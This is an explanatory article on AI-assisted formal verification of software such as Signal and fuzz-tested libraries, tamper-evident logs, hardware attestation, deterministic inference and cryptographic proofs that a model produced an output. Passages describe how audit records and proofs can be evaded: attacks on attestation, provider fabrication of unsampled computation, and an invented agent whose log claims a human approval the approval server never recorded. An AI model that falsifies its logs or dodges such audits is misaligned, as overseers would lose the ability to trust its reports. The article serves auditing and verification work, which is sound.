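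To test whether the method could tell good code from bad, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the system produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure. This is much stronger evidence of insecurity than a failed attempt to prove the code secure. A WIRED article quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) blurs the difference by reporting that the old versions "could not be formally verified". Two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both beforehand.

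The proofs cover less than some headlines suggest. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the binary was a harness, a small program built around the libsignal library, and that it covered one-to-one sessions and messaging. It did not cover other parts of libsignal. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof relies on assumptions about what the low-level cryptographic operations do. All the theorems would still hold if someone added code to the app that copied messages before encryption.

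DeepMind's four-week project also benefited from earlier work. Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, had already proved properties of the core of Signal's new post-quantum code, such as that certain mistakes cannot crash it. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* says that these proofs run again whenever Signal's engineers change the code. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says that earlier verification work of this kind made DeepMind's faster. It adds that Google has not disclosed the project's cost.

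DeepMind has released the proofs, so outsiders can check them in Lean without trusting the company or its agents. The four weeks and the 1% are DeepMind's own figures, and checking the proofs can't confirm them. Signal's chief technology officer welcomed the result, but that doesn't amount to an audit. An independent review of the 26,000 trusted lines would be more valuable than DeepMind's figures or the Signal officer's endorsement.

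Developers can make such a review easier by planning for it. In August 2026, a programmer released a C library for digital signatures, intended for use in Bitcoin, with Rocq proofs written mostly by language models. The library comes with a tutorial that shows readers who have never used Rocq how to judge the definitions and the final theorem.

### Proofs from existing fuzz tests

Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, avoided most of the work of writing specifications in a project they reported in October 2026. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, Claude started from fuzz tests that already existed for 123 open-source libraries. A fuzz test passes random data to a library through a small function, its entry point, and watches for crashes. Claude turned each test into a mathematical specification, roughly of this form:

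for every input b that meets the stated conditions, running the entry point on b does not crash.

The fuzz test tries millions of values of b, while the proof covers every possible value. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq checked them. As with Signal, the proofs are about machine code, in this case for RISC-V, an open processor design.

Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed. In one decompression routine, a counter could drop below zero and wrap round to the largest possible value, so a loop that should have stopped could keep writing past the end of its memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers would be unlikely to find it because they mostly use small inputs, which run faster. Claude repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

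These specifications are easy to write, but they require little of the program. A decompressor that never crashes but returns the wrong text would pass. Anthropic stresses that verified software is not free of errors, and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment. Most computers also don't use RISC-V processors, and the same library compiled for an Intel chip would need its own proof because its instructions are different.

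RBC-Ukraine's report mentions no outside check of the numbers. The bugs are easier to confirm than the proofs because a library's maintainers can run the input Anthropic supplies and see whether the program crashes.

Theorem had used a similar idea earlier in *lf-lean*, which describes a tool that takes Rocq source code and generates the theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. A model then writes both the translation and the proof. The original program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one for each program. This works well for translations and rewrites, but it is less useful for a new program or for an old one that has always been wrong.

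### Cryptographic code in Rust

Microsoft is rewriting parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, from C into Rust. Its researchers use Aeneas to translate the Rust into Lean, where they can prove that the code meets its specification.

Cryptographic algorithms are well suited to formal verification. Standards bodies publish them as exact sequences of arithmetic operations, so an engineer can copy a specification almost line by line from the standard. A hospital's rules for sedation are not written in such an exact form. Small errors in cryptographic code can also expose every user at once, so companies have more reason to pay for a proof.

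*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) combines this kind of translation with AI provers and applies it to software for a zkEVM, a system that runs Ethereum transactions and produces a short piece of data that other computers can use to check that it ran them correctly. (Cryptographers call this data a proof, but the system computes a new one for each batch of transactions and doesn't use Lean to do so.) The software was not written for verification and includes functions from Plonky3, a Rust library for building such systems.

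One of these functions, fold_matrix, carries out a step that halves a long list of numbers. The numbers are values of a polynomial p at pairs of points x and −x. For each pair, the function computes

q(x²) = (p(x) + p(−x))/2 + β · (p(x) − p(−x))/(2x)

where β is a random number. The first fraction keeps the even powers of p and the second keeps the odd ones. Take p(x) = 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³ and β = 10. The even powers give 1 + 3y and the odd ones 2 + 4y, where y stands for x², so q(y) should be (1 + 3y) + 10(2 + 4y) = 21 + 43y. At x = 1, the list contains p(1) = 10 and p(−1) = −2, and the formula gives 4 + 10 × 6 = 64, which is indeed 21 + 43. The real software uses a different arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a large prime, but the algebra is the same. The specification says that the new list always consists of values of the right q.

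Aeneas and a similar translator, Hax, couldn't handle fold_matrix as it stood. In *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, Runtime Verification, a company involved in the project, describes rewriting it as a simpler function, fold_step, and calls the two semantically equivalent. A theorem about fold_step doesn't prove that equivalence, which needs separate evidence. The translators also exclude "unsafe" Rust, code in which the programmer turns off some of the compiler's protections, often for speed.

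Two commercial provers, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph, contributed to the project. Aleph submitted its proofs to the project's public code repository, as a human contributor would, and anyone can check them with Lean. Two of them show that the number of values merged at each step does not exceed a maximum or overshoot a target. These theorems are modest, and people still did the harder work of designing the specifications. Harmonic also offers Aristotle for C programs and for Verilog, a language for describing circuits.

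### Benchmarks and programs written from scratch

Benchmarks count failures, which companies can choose not to announce. CLEVER, a benchmark from 2025, contains 161 small programming problems described in English. For each problem, an AI system has to write a formal specification in Lean and prove it equivalent to an expert-written one that it cannot see while drafting. It then has to write a program and prove that the program meets the specification. The first proof catches wrong specifications, but only because experts have already written correct ones. In the original tests, no system completed more than one problem.

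Provers have improved greatly since then. On the *VERINA* benchmark, also from 2025, the best general-purpose models at first found fewer than 5% of the proofs in one attempt. Logical Intelligence now claims 100% for its *Aleph Prover* and 96.8% for Aristotle. On 100 tasks from real software projects, the company reports 94% for Aleph, 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These are a vendor's figures for its own product and its competitors. Even if they are right, most *VERINA* tasks are single short functions, so a perfect score doesn't mean that a prover can handle a library like libsignal.

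Agents can also write a program together with its proof, which is often easier than verifying a program written without proof in mind. In one experiment, an agent built a RISC-V interpreter, which carries out RISC-V processor instructions in software. It separated pure calculation, such as adding two registers, from code with outside effects, such as reading a file. For the pure part, it wrote specifications, programs and proofs in Rocq, and a tool extracted C++ code from the Rocq programs. The agent wrote the rest directly in C++, without proofs.

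The agent produced an interpreter for all 47 instructions of the basic 32-bit RISC-V set within 30 minutes, with 1,859 lines of Rocq and 2,848 lines of extracted C++. It had no human help after receiving the requirements, and the interpreter passed all 265 tests. But a language model also wrote the tests, and the agent wrote the specifications. If the models misread the rule for an instruction in the same way, the mistake would pass both the proof and the tests. Comparing the interpreter with a real RISC-V processor, or with the official formal definition of the instruction set, would be a better test.

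## Records that outsiders can check

A formal proof covers every possible run of a program, but after a patient is harmed, investigators want to know about one particular run. They will ask what the infusion system did, which model and code it used, whether that software was actually running, and whether the model proposed the rate in the log. Keeping a log that reveals later changes takes almost no computing, but proving that a large language model produced a given text still takes dozens of times as much computing as producing it.

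### What did the system do?

Engineers make a log tamper-evident with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 32 bytes. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash, so a hash serves as a fingerprint. In a hash chain, the logging program stores entry eᵢ together with

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

where H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry. Suppose an administrator edits entry 500 so that a rate of 15 ml/h becomes 5 ml/h. The entry no longer matches h₅₀₀. If the administrator replaces h₅₀₀ too, entry 501 no longer matches its own hash, and so on to the end of the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission service for AI agents that chains all its decisions in this way, with a checker that recomputes the chain and reports the first break.

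Someone who controls the whole database can change an entry and recompute every later hash in seconds, leaving no break in the chain. An outsider can detect the forgery only with a copy of the latest hash saved before the change. The service in *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators copy that hash to storage where nobody can overwrite it. A regulator who receives the latest 32-byte hash every Friday can detect any later change to the entries up to that Friday. Without such a copy, auditors still have to trust the organisation that runs the log, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

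To check one entry against Friday's hash, the regulator needs every entry from that one to Friday's last, including entries about other patients. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. For four entries, the program computes

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(e₂), h₃ = H(e₃), h₄ = H(e₄)

a = H(h₁, h₂), b = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(a, b)

and the regulator keeps only the root. To show that e₃ is in the log, the hospital supplies e₃, h₄ and a. The regulator computes h₃ from e₃, then b from h₃ and h₄, then the root from a and b, and compares the result with the stored root. Four entries require two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 2²⁰ entries, about two years of decisions for one pump at one a minute, requires 20 hashes, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. The hospital can store all the hashes in the tree in about 67 megabytes.

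Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees on a much larger scale. Its logs also provide consistency proofs, which use last week's root and today's to show that the log still begins with all of last week's entries. According to *Right to History* (2026), researchers have shown that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. An operator could still show one log to the regulator and another to the patient's lawyer, so the regulator and the lawyer have to compare roots.

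Hashes can leak private data. If an entry contains only a rate, someone who has its hash can hash every plausible rate and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. The chain in *aiAuthZ* covers fingerprints of the contents, so the operator can erase old encrypted contents and auditors can still check the chain. They can then confirm that a decision was made and what its outcome was, but not what the request contained.

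Hashes can't reveal events that the system never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes an encrypted log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. To find missing entries, an auditor has to compare the log with an independently written record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log contains a confirmation in the chat window for an email to a press address, but the server that issues approvals has no record of approving it. If the server's log is complete, this one email refutes the claim. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery recorded by the mail gateway, which the agent doesn't control, with an approval. For another email, the server has lost the relevant hour of its log, so it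 remains unknown whether a person approved it.

In the infusion system, the pump's own count of motor steps could serve the same purpose as the gateway. If the count shows that the pump delivered 40 ml but the logged commands add up to 38 ml, then either some commands never reached the log or one of the two records is wrong.

A program can also compare logged events with a formal model. In *From Specs to Apps*, Said and Morio (2026) did this for Signal's desktop app and WhatsApp's web client. Their monitor follows the cryptographic calls and network messages and reports any that the model does not permit. It revealed undocumented differences between the original Signal library and WhatsApp's version. The result covers only the runs they observed, and they had to trust the code that captured the events.

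### Which model and code did it use?

Each log entry can include the hashes of the model file and the program that loaded it. The developer signs a hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is the developer's. Large models come in many files, so model-signing tools sign a list of the files' hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of such a tool in 2025. *NovaFabric* (2026) uses a signing format from the software industry to sign the record of an agent's whole session, and includes a trusted timestamp.

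A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed exactly these files, but not that the model in them is any good. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, add that a cryptographic commitment binds particular parameters, not a marketing name. A company could sign a cheap model and sell it under the name of an expensive one, unless someone else keeps the register of which name refers to which parameters.

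A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product, with versions and hashes. For the infusion system, it would include the model, the file parser, the runtime and, ideally, the training data. The common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and data sets. When researchers reported flaws in code that reads GGUF files, a hospital with such lists could have searched them for the affected library. But the supplier writes the list and can leave things out. A supplier that regards its training data as a trade secret can publish a hash instead of the data. The hash commits the supplier to a particular data set without revealing it, but an auditor can't assess the quality of the data until the supplier hands it over.

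Programmers read source code, but the pump runs a file compiled from it. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. An auditor can then compile the reviewed source, hash the result and compare that hash with the hash of the file on the pump. For the two to match, developers have to keep details such as the time of compilation out of the file. A match doesn't rule out a faulty compiler, because the auditor uses the same one.

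For a model, the equivalent would be to repeat the training and get identical parameters. This is becoming technically possible. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training software that always adds numbers in the same order, so that runs can be repeated exactly. But the auditor would need the training data and enough money to train the model again. In practice, auditors can rebuild the code around a model but have to accept its parameters without reproducing them.

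### Was that software actually running?

The hospital's server could log the hash of an approved model while running a different model. Attestation, which relies on the processor, is meant to detect this.

1. **Measurement.** When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads.
2. **Signature.** The processor signs this hash, together with a fresh random number from the auditor, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. The random number prevents the server from replaying an old answer.
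3. **Comparison.** The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. If the build is reproducible, the auditor can compute the expected hash from the source code.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this works for a language model, which also needs a GPU. The main processor and the GPU each supply a signed report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the reports pass the check. The hardware encrypts the traffic between the two processors.

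Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes the hash of every production release in an append-only log and lets researchers inspect the software. Before sending each request, the device automatically checks the servers' attestations against the log and encrypts the request only for servers that match, so a server with secretly altered software could not decrypt it. However, Apple also makes the processors and certifies their keys, so customers still have to trust its hardware.

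Attestation usually covers the software at launch, so if a malformed file later lets an attacker take over the runtime, the signed hash stays the same. Attestation also doesn't show that a program is well written. *PAL\*M* (2026), which extends attestation to properties of generative models, assumes that Intel's processor and Nvidia's GPU work as described.

Recent attacks have weakened that assumption. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protected virtual machines, lists three that work through the memory hardware. BadRAM and Battering RAM make two addresses refer to the same physical memory, so an attacker can use one address to reach data protected at the other. In TEE.fail, researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. Such attacks require physical access to the machine. The operator of a data centre has that access and may also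 be the party being audited.

Another attack needs only software. AMD derives each signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware version, so a signature with the newest key is meant to show that the machine has the newest firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to run code on outdated firmware in AMD's first generation of these processors and extract the secret. An attacker can then compute the keys for newer firmware and sign a false report that would pass the comparison in step 3.

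### Did this model produce this output?

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on special hardware can rerun the model on the recorded input and compare the results. This is easy for the infusion model, because the network is small and the hospital holds the file. Hosted language models are harder to check this way, because they often return different text for the same request, even when the user fixes the random seed.

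The cause is again the order in which computers add rounded numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced the changing order mainly to batching. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server processes several users' requests together, and that the batch size affects how the GPU splits up its sums. A user's result therefore depends on how busy the service is. If two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text can change too.

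Kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size solve this problem but run more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5% for the first implementation and 34% for a later one in SGLang, a widely used inference engine. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required deterministic output cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a negligible slowdown for kernels written specially for its own model. Much of the slowdown therefore seems to come from a lack of tuning.

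"Deterministic" modes are also less reliable than their name suggests. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores that engines computed for the same text in different ways. In one test, especially relevant to auditors, the engine generated a reply piece by piece, then read the finished reply in one pass, which is the quick way to check a recorded answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, one configuration of SGLang's deterministic mode gave identical scores in only 3 of 384 comparisons, though other configurations matched every time. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations of the two leading engines' deterministic modes showed mismatches in every kind of test.

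Qin and colleagues then built Vosti, an engine with a machine-checked proof that scheduling and the reuse of stored results never change the scores. A separate tool proves the same for the GPU kernels, although users must trust the compiler that translates them. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than the vLLM engine's deterministic modes but more slowly than its ordinary modes. Vosti's proof covers only repeatability, so an engine that made the same arithmetic mistake every time would also satisfy the definition.

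A customer of a commercial AI service usually cannot rerun the computation that produced a reply. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the customer lacks the model's parameters, the random seed, and the hidden instructions that the provider adds to the prompt. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could have all three.

Some methods let an auditor check a result without rerunning the whole computation. In *refereed delegation*, two providers run the same model, and if their answers differ, they search for the first step at which their computations diverge. They halve the search range each round, so they can find that step among 2²⁰ steps in 20 rounds, and the auditor recomputes only that step. The method requires at least one provider to be honest and both to compute deterministically.

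*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking a model's computation that needs only one provider. The provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to the output of every neuron. The auditor picks a random neuron in the last layer and checks that its output follows from its inputs and the model's parameters. The auditor then moves to one of those inputs and repeats the check, continuing back to the first layer. The provider's extra work takes milliseconds. In tests with an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, the method caught substituted models and several attempts to forge a computation. Its security against cleverer forgeries is a conjecture, and the checks reveal some of the model's parameters.

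### Proving an output without revealing the model

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor, without revealing the parameters, that a model it has committed to produced an output. Unlike a proof in Lean, such a proof is a piece of data about one run. The provider writes the run as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. It uses lookup tables for functions such as exponentials. Most of the remaining computation is sums of products, as in matrix multiplication.

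A method called sumcheck lets the auditor check a huge sum without adding it up. Suppose the provider claims that the values of g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy add up to 11 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the claim is correct.

1. The provider sends s(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 2 + 7x. The auditor checks that s(0) + s(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The auditor picks a random x, say 5, and computes s(5) = 37. The provider sends t(y) = g(5, y) = 11 + 15y, and the auditor checks that t(0) + t(1) = 11 + 26 = 37.
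3. The auditor picks a random y, say 4, and checks that t(4) = 71 equals g(5, 4) = 1 + 10 + 60 = 71.

If the provider claims 12 instead, it has to send a false line in step 1, such as 2 + 8x. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so at a random x the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value, here 42 instead of 37. The provider then needs another false line in step 2, and step 3 exposes it unless the auditor picks the one y where the false line meets the true one. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds. In a real system, g contains the model's secret parameters, so the auditor can't compute the last value directly. The provider supplies that value, along with evidence that it fits the commitment.

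Proving that a model ran correctly takes far more computation than running it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits and have to account for every intermediate result. They cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. In their own tests, proving a step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has, but took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

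Proofs of inference have become much faster. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days (tokens are words or pieces of words). That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but newer systems prove a whole sequence at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens and costs about 6.4 cents. Anthropic's FlashProve works with a 401-billion-parameter model that uses about 16 billion parameters for each token. Song reports an overhead of 71 to 93 times the normal processing time for the same input.

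| System | Model size (parameters) | What it proved | Time or speed | Proof size | Hides the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, 16 billion active | Batches of 24 texts, 1,024 tokens each | About 111 tokens/s | 18.8 MB | Yes |
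| Seal, Then Sample | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of one run | 1,259 s | 4.3 MiB | No |

The hardware and security levels differ between rows, so the table isn't a ranking. The FlashProve row comes from Solberg, who develops a competing system. Proofs can be slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a proving time of almost nine minutes for 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, using 32 processor threads and no GPU.

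Much of the work of proving depends on the size of the model, not the length of the text, so providers can reduce it by combining requests. Lim and Yong proved twelve requests together in 182 seconds, 6.5 times faster than separately. Providers can also prove only some parts of a run. In their 70-billion-parameter test, Lim and Yong always proved the first and last parts and chose three of the other 161 at random. A single false part among the 161 therefore had a 1.9% chance (3/161) of being detected. If the provider cheated in the same way every time, 37 independent audits would give a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 would give a 95% chance.

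The auditor has to pick the random sample after the provider has committed to the run. Otherwise the provider can fabricate a part, see which parts the sample includes, and start again until the sample misses the fabrication. With GPT-2, one such attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Song's system also proves only samples of the computation. At its default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply without failing the check. Lowering this tolerance to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

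Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would leak a secret model, so Sable as it stands suits only models whose parameters are already public. FlashProve hides the parameters, but by default each proof covers only one token, the most likely next one after the given text. It doesn't check random sampling, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply.

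Most of these proofs also concern a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary inference with rounded fractions is hard to express in exact equations. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. If a provider serves the original model but proves the whole-number version, the proof may be about a different reply from the one the customer received. Song's system avoids this problem by checking the ordinary computation within stated rounding limits.

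A proof of inference establishes only that the model computed a particular output from a particular input. The proof is just as valid if the infusion model proposes ten times the right dose or receives another patient's blood pressure. The auditor also has to trust the program that checks the proof. Anthropic's researchers proved FlashProve's protocol secure in Lean, but they tested the C++ and GPU code that implements it rather than proving it correct.

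## What a proof leaves uncovered

A correctness theorem always has conditions. The dose check keeps the total below the limit only if the meter is accurate, the pump stops in time and nothing else sets the rate. A verified system can therefore cause harm without contradicting its proof. The specification may omit a requirement, or an assumption about the hardware or the patient may be false. The trusted base may also contain a bug, and unproved code next to the verified component may malfunction.

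### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The dose check's fallback is to stop the pump. This can also be dangerous for a sedated patient on a ventilator, who may wake up and pull out the breathing tube. The proof would still be valid, since nobody wrote a lower limit into the specification.

Suppose the engineer adds a requirement that the patient receive at least 1 ml/h for the six hours left on the ventilator. If the total so far is D = 38 ml and the limit is Dmax = 40 ml, no choice of rates satisfies both requirements, because the minimum alone would bring the total to 44 ml. The check has to act earlier. It could reserve 1 ml for every remaining hour, so that with six hours to go the total must not exceed 34 ml. If the patient then needs the ventilator for two hours longer than planned, the reserve is too small and one of the limits has to be relaxed. Choosing which one is a medical decision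 that can't be made with a prover.

The reporter Cade Metz makes the general point that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. If a language model drafts the specification, gaps in it may be harder to notice. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proofs and founded the company Proofcraft, warn that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia.

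Engineers can test a specification, although they can't prove that it captures what people want. In 2024 Eli Goldweber and his colleagues at the University of Michigan presented IronSpec, a set of methods for testing specifications. They tried it on 14 specifications, including six from real verified software, and found ten bugs across all six of those.

One of their methods makes the specification slightly stricter and checks whether the code still meets it. For example, the tool might add to the first specification of clamp the condition that r = lo whenever x < lo. The original code also satisfies this stricter version, which suggests the first one was too weak. An engineer still has to judge each suggestion, because some of the stricter versions only describe incidental behavior of the code.

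### Assumptions about the hardware and the patient

Suppose the meter reads 38 ml when the patient has actually received 39, and assume for simplicity that the pump stops at once. The model proposes 4 ml/h for the next half hour. The check accepts this because 38 + 2 = 40, but the true total reaches 41 ml, even though every line of code has met its specification.

The engineer can instead make the weaker assumption that the meter is never wrong by more than 1 ml, and have the check add 1 ml to every reading. At a reading of 38 ml, the check would then accept at most 2 ml/h, since 39 + 1 = 40, and the true total would stay within the limit. However, a patient whose meter is accurate could receive only 39 ml. A wider margin would make the assumption more likely to hold but would make the pump less useful. A margin also doesn't help if the tube leaks and the drug never reaches the patient.

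Proofs about software also assume that memory keeps its contents. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that on many memory chips, repeatedly reading the same row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. This attack, known as Rowhammer, could in principle change a dose limit without any program writing to it. seL4's integrity theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers what programs can do through the kernel and assumes the memory works.

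Cryptographic code has a similar problem with running time. If a program takes one path when a bit of the secret key is 0 and a slower path when it is 1, an attacker may be able to work out the key by timing the program. Programmers therefore write code that takes the same path for every key, but compilers sometimes turn it back into separate paths. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) acknowledges this problem with libcrux, a cryptographic library maintained by his company, Cryspen. Cryspen doesn't prove that the compiled library resists timing attacks.

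### Bugs in the trusted base and in unproved code

The best evidence about where verified software fails comes from attempts to break it. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published the results of testing compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared how the compiled versions behaved. Over three years they reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including some in CompCert, the verified C compiler.

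The CompCert bugs that produced wrong code were in parts without a proof, such as the early stage that translated C source into the first language covered by the theorem. Another problem came from CompCert's formal description of PowerPC processors, which omitted the limit on the size of numbers in an instruction. The compiler could therefore produce invalid PowerPC instructions, which the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected.

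Yang and his colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, where every other compiler they tested had some. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. This is about the strongest evidence there is for formal verification. It also shows that a proof of a compiler's middle stages doesn't protect the stages before and after them.

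In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and his colleagues at the University of Washington examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems, which run on several machines that have to agree on shared data. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code between the verified program and the operating system | 11 |
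| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

One of the tool bugs caused a solver crash to be counted as a successful proof. The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols themselves, which are the hardest part to get right by hand. They then wrote a toolkit for testing the boundary between proved and unproved code, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. In the infusion system, the equivalent boundary would be the code that unpacks a network message into a proposed rate, or that writes the approved rate to the pump's port.

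The software that runs a verified program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding random data to a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. Every compiled Lean program depends on this supporting code, so a single bug there can affect all of them.

Inc. Russia reports that Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further defects in the code using its own tests. Its chief executive, Will Wilson, points out that a proof cannot protect against failing hardware or users' mistakes. The story is plausible given what Fonseca and his colleagues found, but Wilson has a commercial interest in promoting testing, and the article doesn't say whether the defects were in the parts that had been proved.

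### Defects in verified cryptographic libraries

Cryptographic libraries are the verified software that most people use. HACL\*, parts of which run in Firefox and Linux, consists of about 135,000 lines of C generated from 245,000 lines of verified code in F\*, a language for writing programs with proofs. Another 1,800 lines of C, little more than 1% of the total, are unverified stubs that connect the library to particular machines. Bhargavan, who helped to write HACL\*, says that in nine years of use his team twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the stubs, such as mishandled byte order on unusual processors.

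The newer libcrux has had more problems. Symbolic Software (2026), a security consultancy, reports that in late 2025 the library silently produced wrong outputs on some platforms, and in February 2026 the firm began publishing further defects. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint by the firm's founder about libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, lists thirteen of these defects, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order mismatch, caused decryption failures in the post-quantum part of Signal's protocol.

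Another of the nine involved a counter in hpke-rs. Some encryption methods need a number, called a nonce, that never repeats under the same key. The library stored the counter in 32 bits, so after 2³² messages it wrapped round to zero and the nonces repeated, which could let an attacker forge messages. A server sending a thousand messages a second under one key would reach that point after about 50 days. Most conversations would never reach it, but an attempt to prove that the counter never repeats would have failed at once.

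The specification errors are more awkward for a company that sells verification. They concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM works with whole numbers below 3,329 and sometimes compresses them into d bits. To decompress a value y, a program computes 3329·y/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. In whole-number arithmetic, one rounds a division by adding half the divisor first and then dropping the fraction, so the correct formula is

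(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

Compression divides by 3,329, so there the number to add is 1,664. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), the specification of decompression also added 1,664. With d = 1, it turned 0 into 832 and 1 into 2,496, where the standard requires 0 and 1,665. (Symbolic Software adds that the result is wrong for every input at every setting, which is a slight exaggeration. With d = 11, zero still becomes zero, since 1664/2048 rounds down to 0.)

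A second error was in the specification of encryption. Programs convert polynomials to another form to multiply them faster, and have to convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification left out the conversion back in one place, although the specification of decryption, thirty lines further down, included it.

In both cases the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong. Completing the proof should have exposed the mismatch, but nobody had completed it. The build files configured F\* to accept the module that connects the code to the specification without checking its proofs, much as "sorry" lets Lean accept a theorem without a proof.

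Symbolic Software also found a false lemma that a function producing 12-bit values, from 0 to 4,095, only produces values that fit in one bit. Someone had apparently copied it from the one-bit version of the function. F\* would have rejected the lemma if it had checked it, but the module was on a list of slow ones that the build skipped by default, and a search of the whole repository found no automated run that turned the checking on. Cryspen's status page listed the module as fully verified, while a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

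On the day that report came out, Bhargavan published a general defence of Cryspen's methods. He wrote that recent bugs had appeared in an unverified wrapper and in a fallback for particular processors, and he blamed himself for those in the fallback. He added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". The ML-KEM findings don't refute this if "code" means the program that users run, because the program computed the right values. But a buyer would probably take "verified" to mean that someone had checked the proofs. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the repository must pass verification again before the team merges it. This is hard to reconcile with a build that skips the slow modules, unless skipped modules count as having passed.

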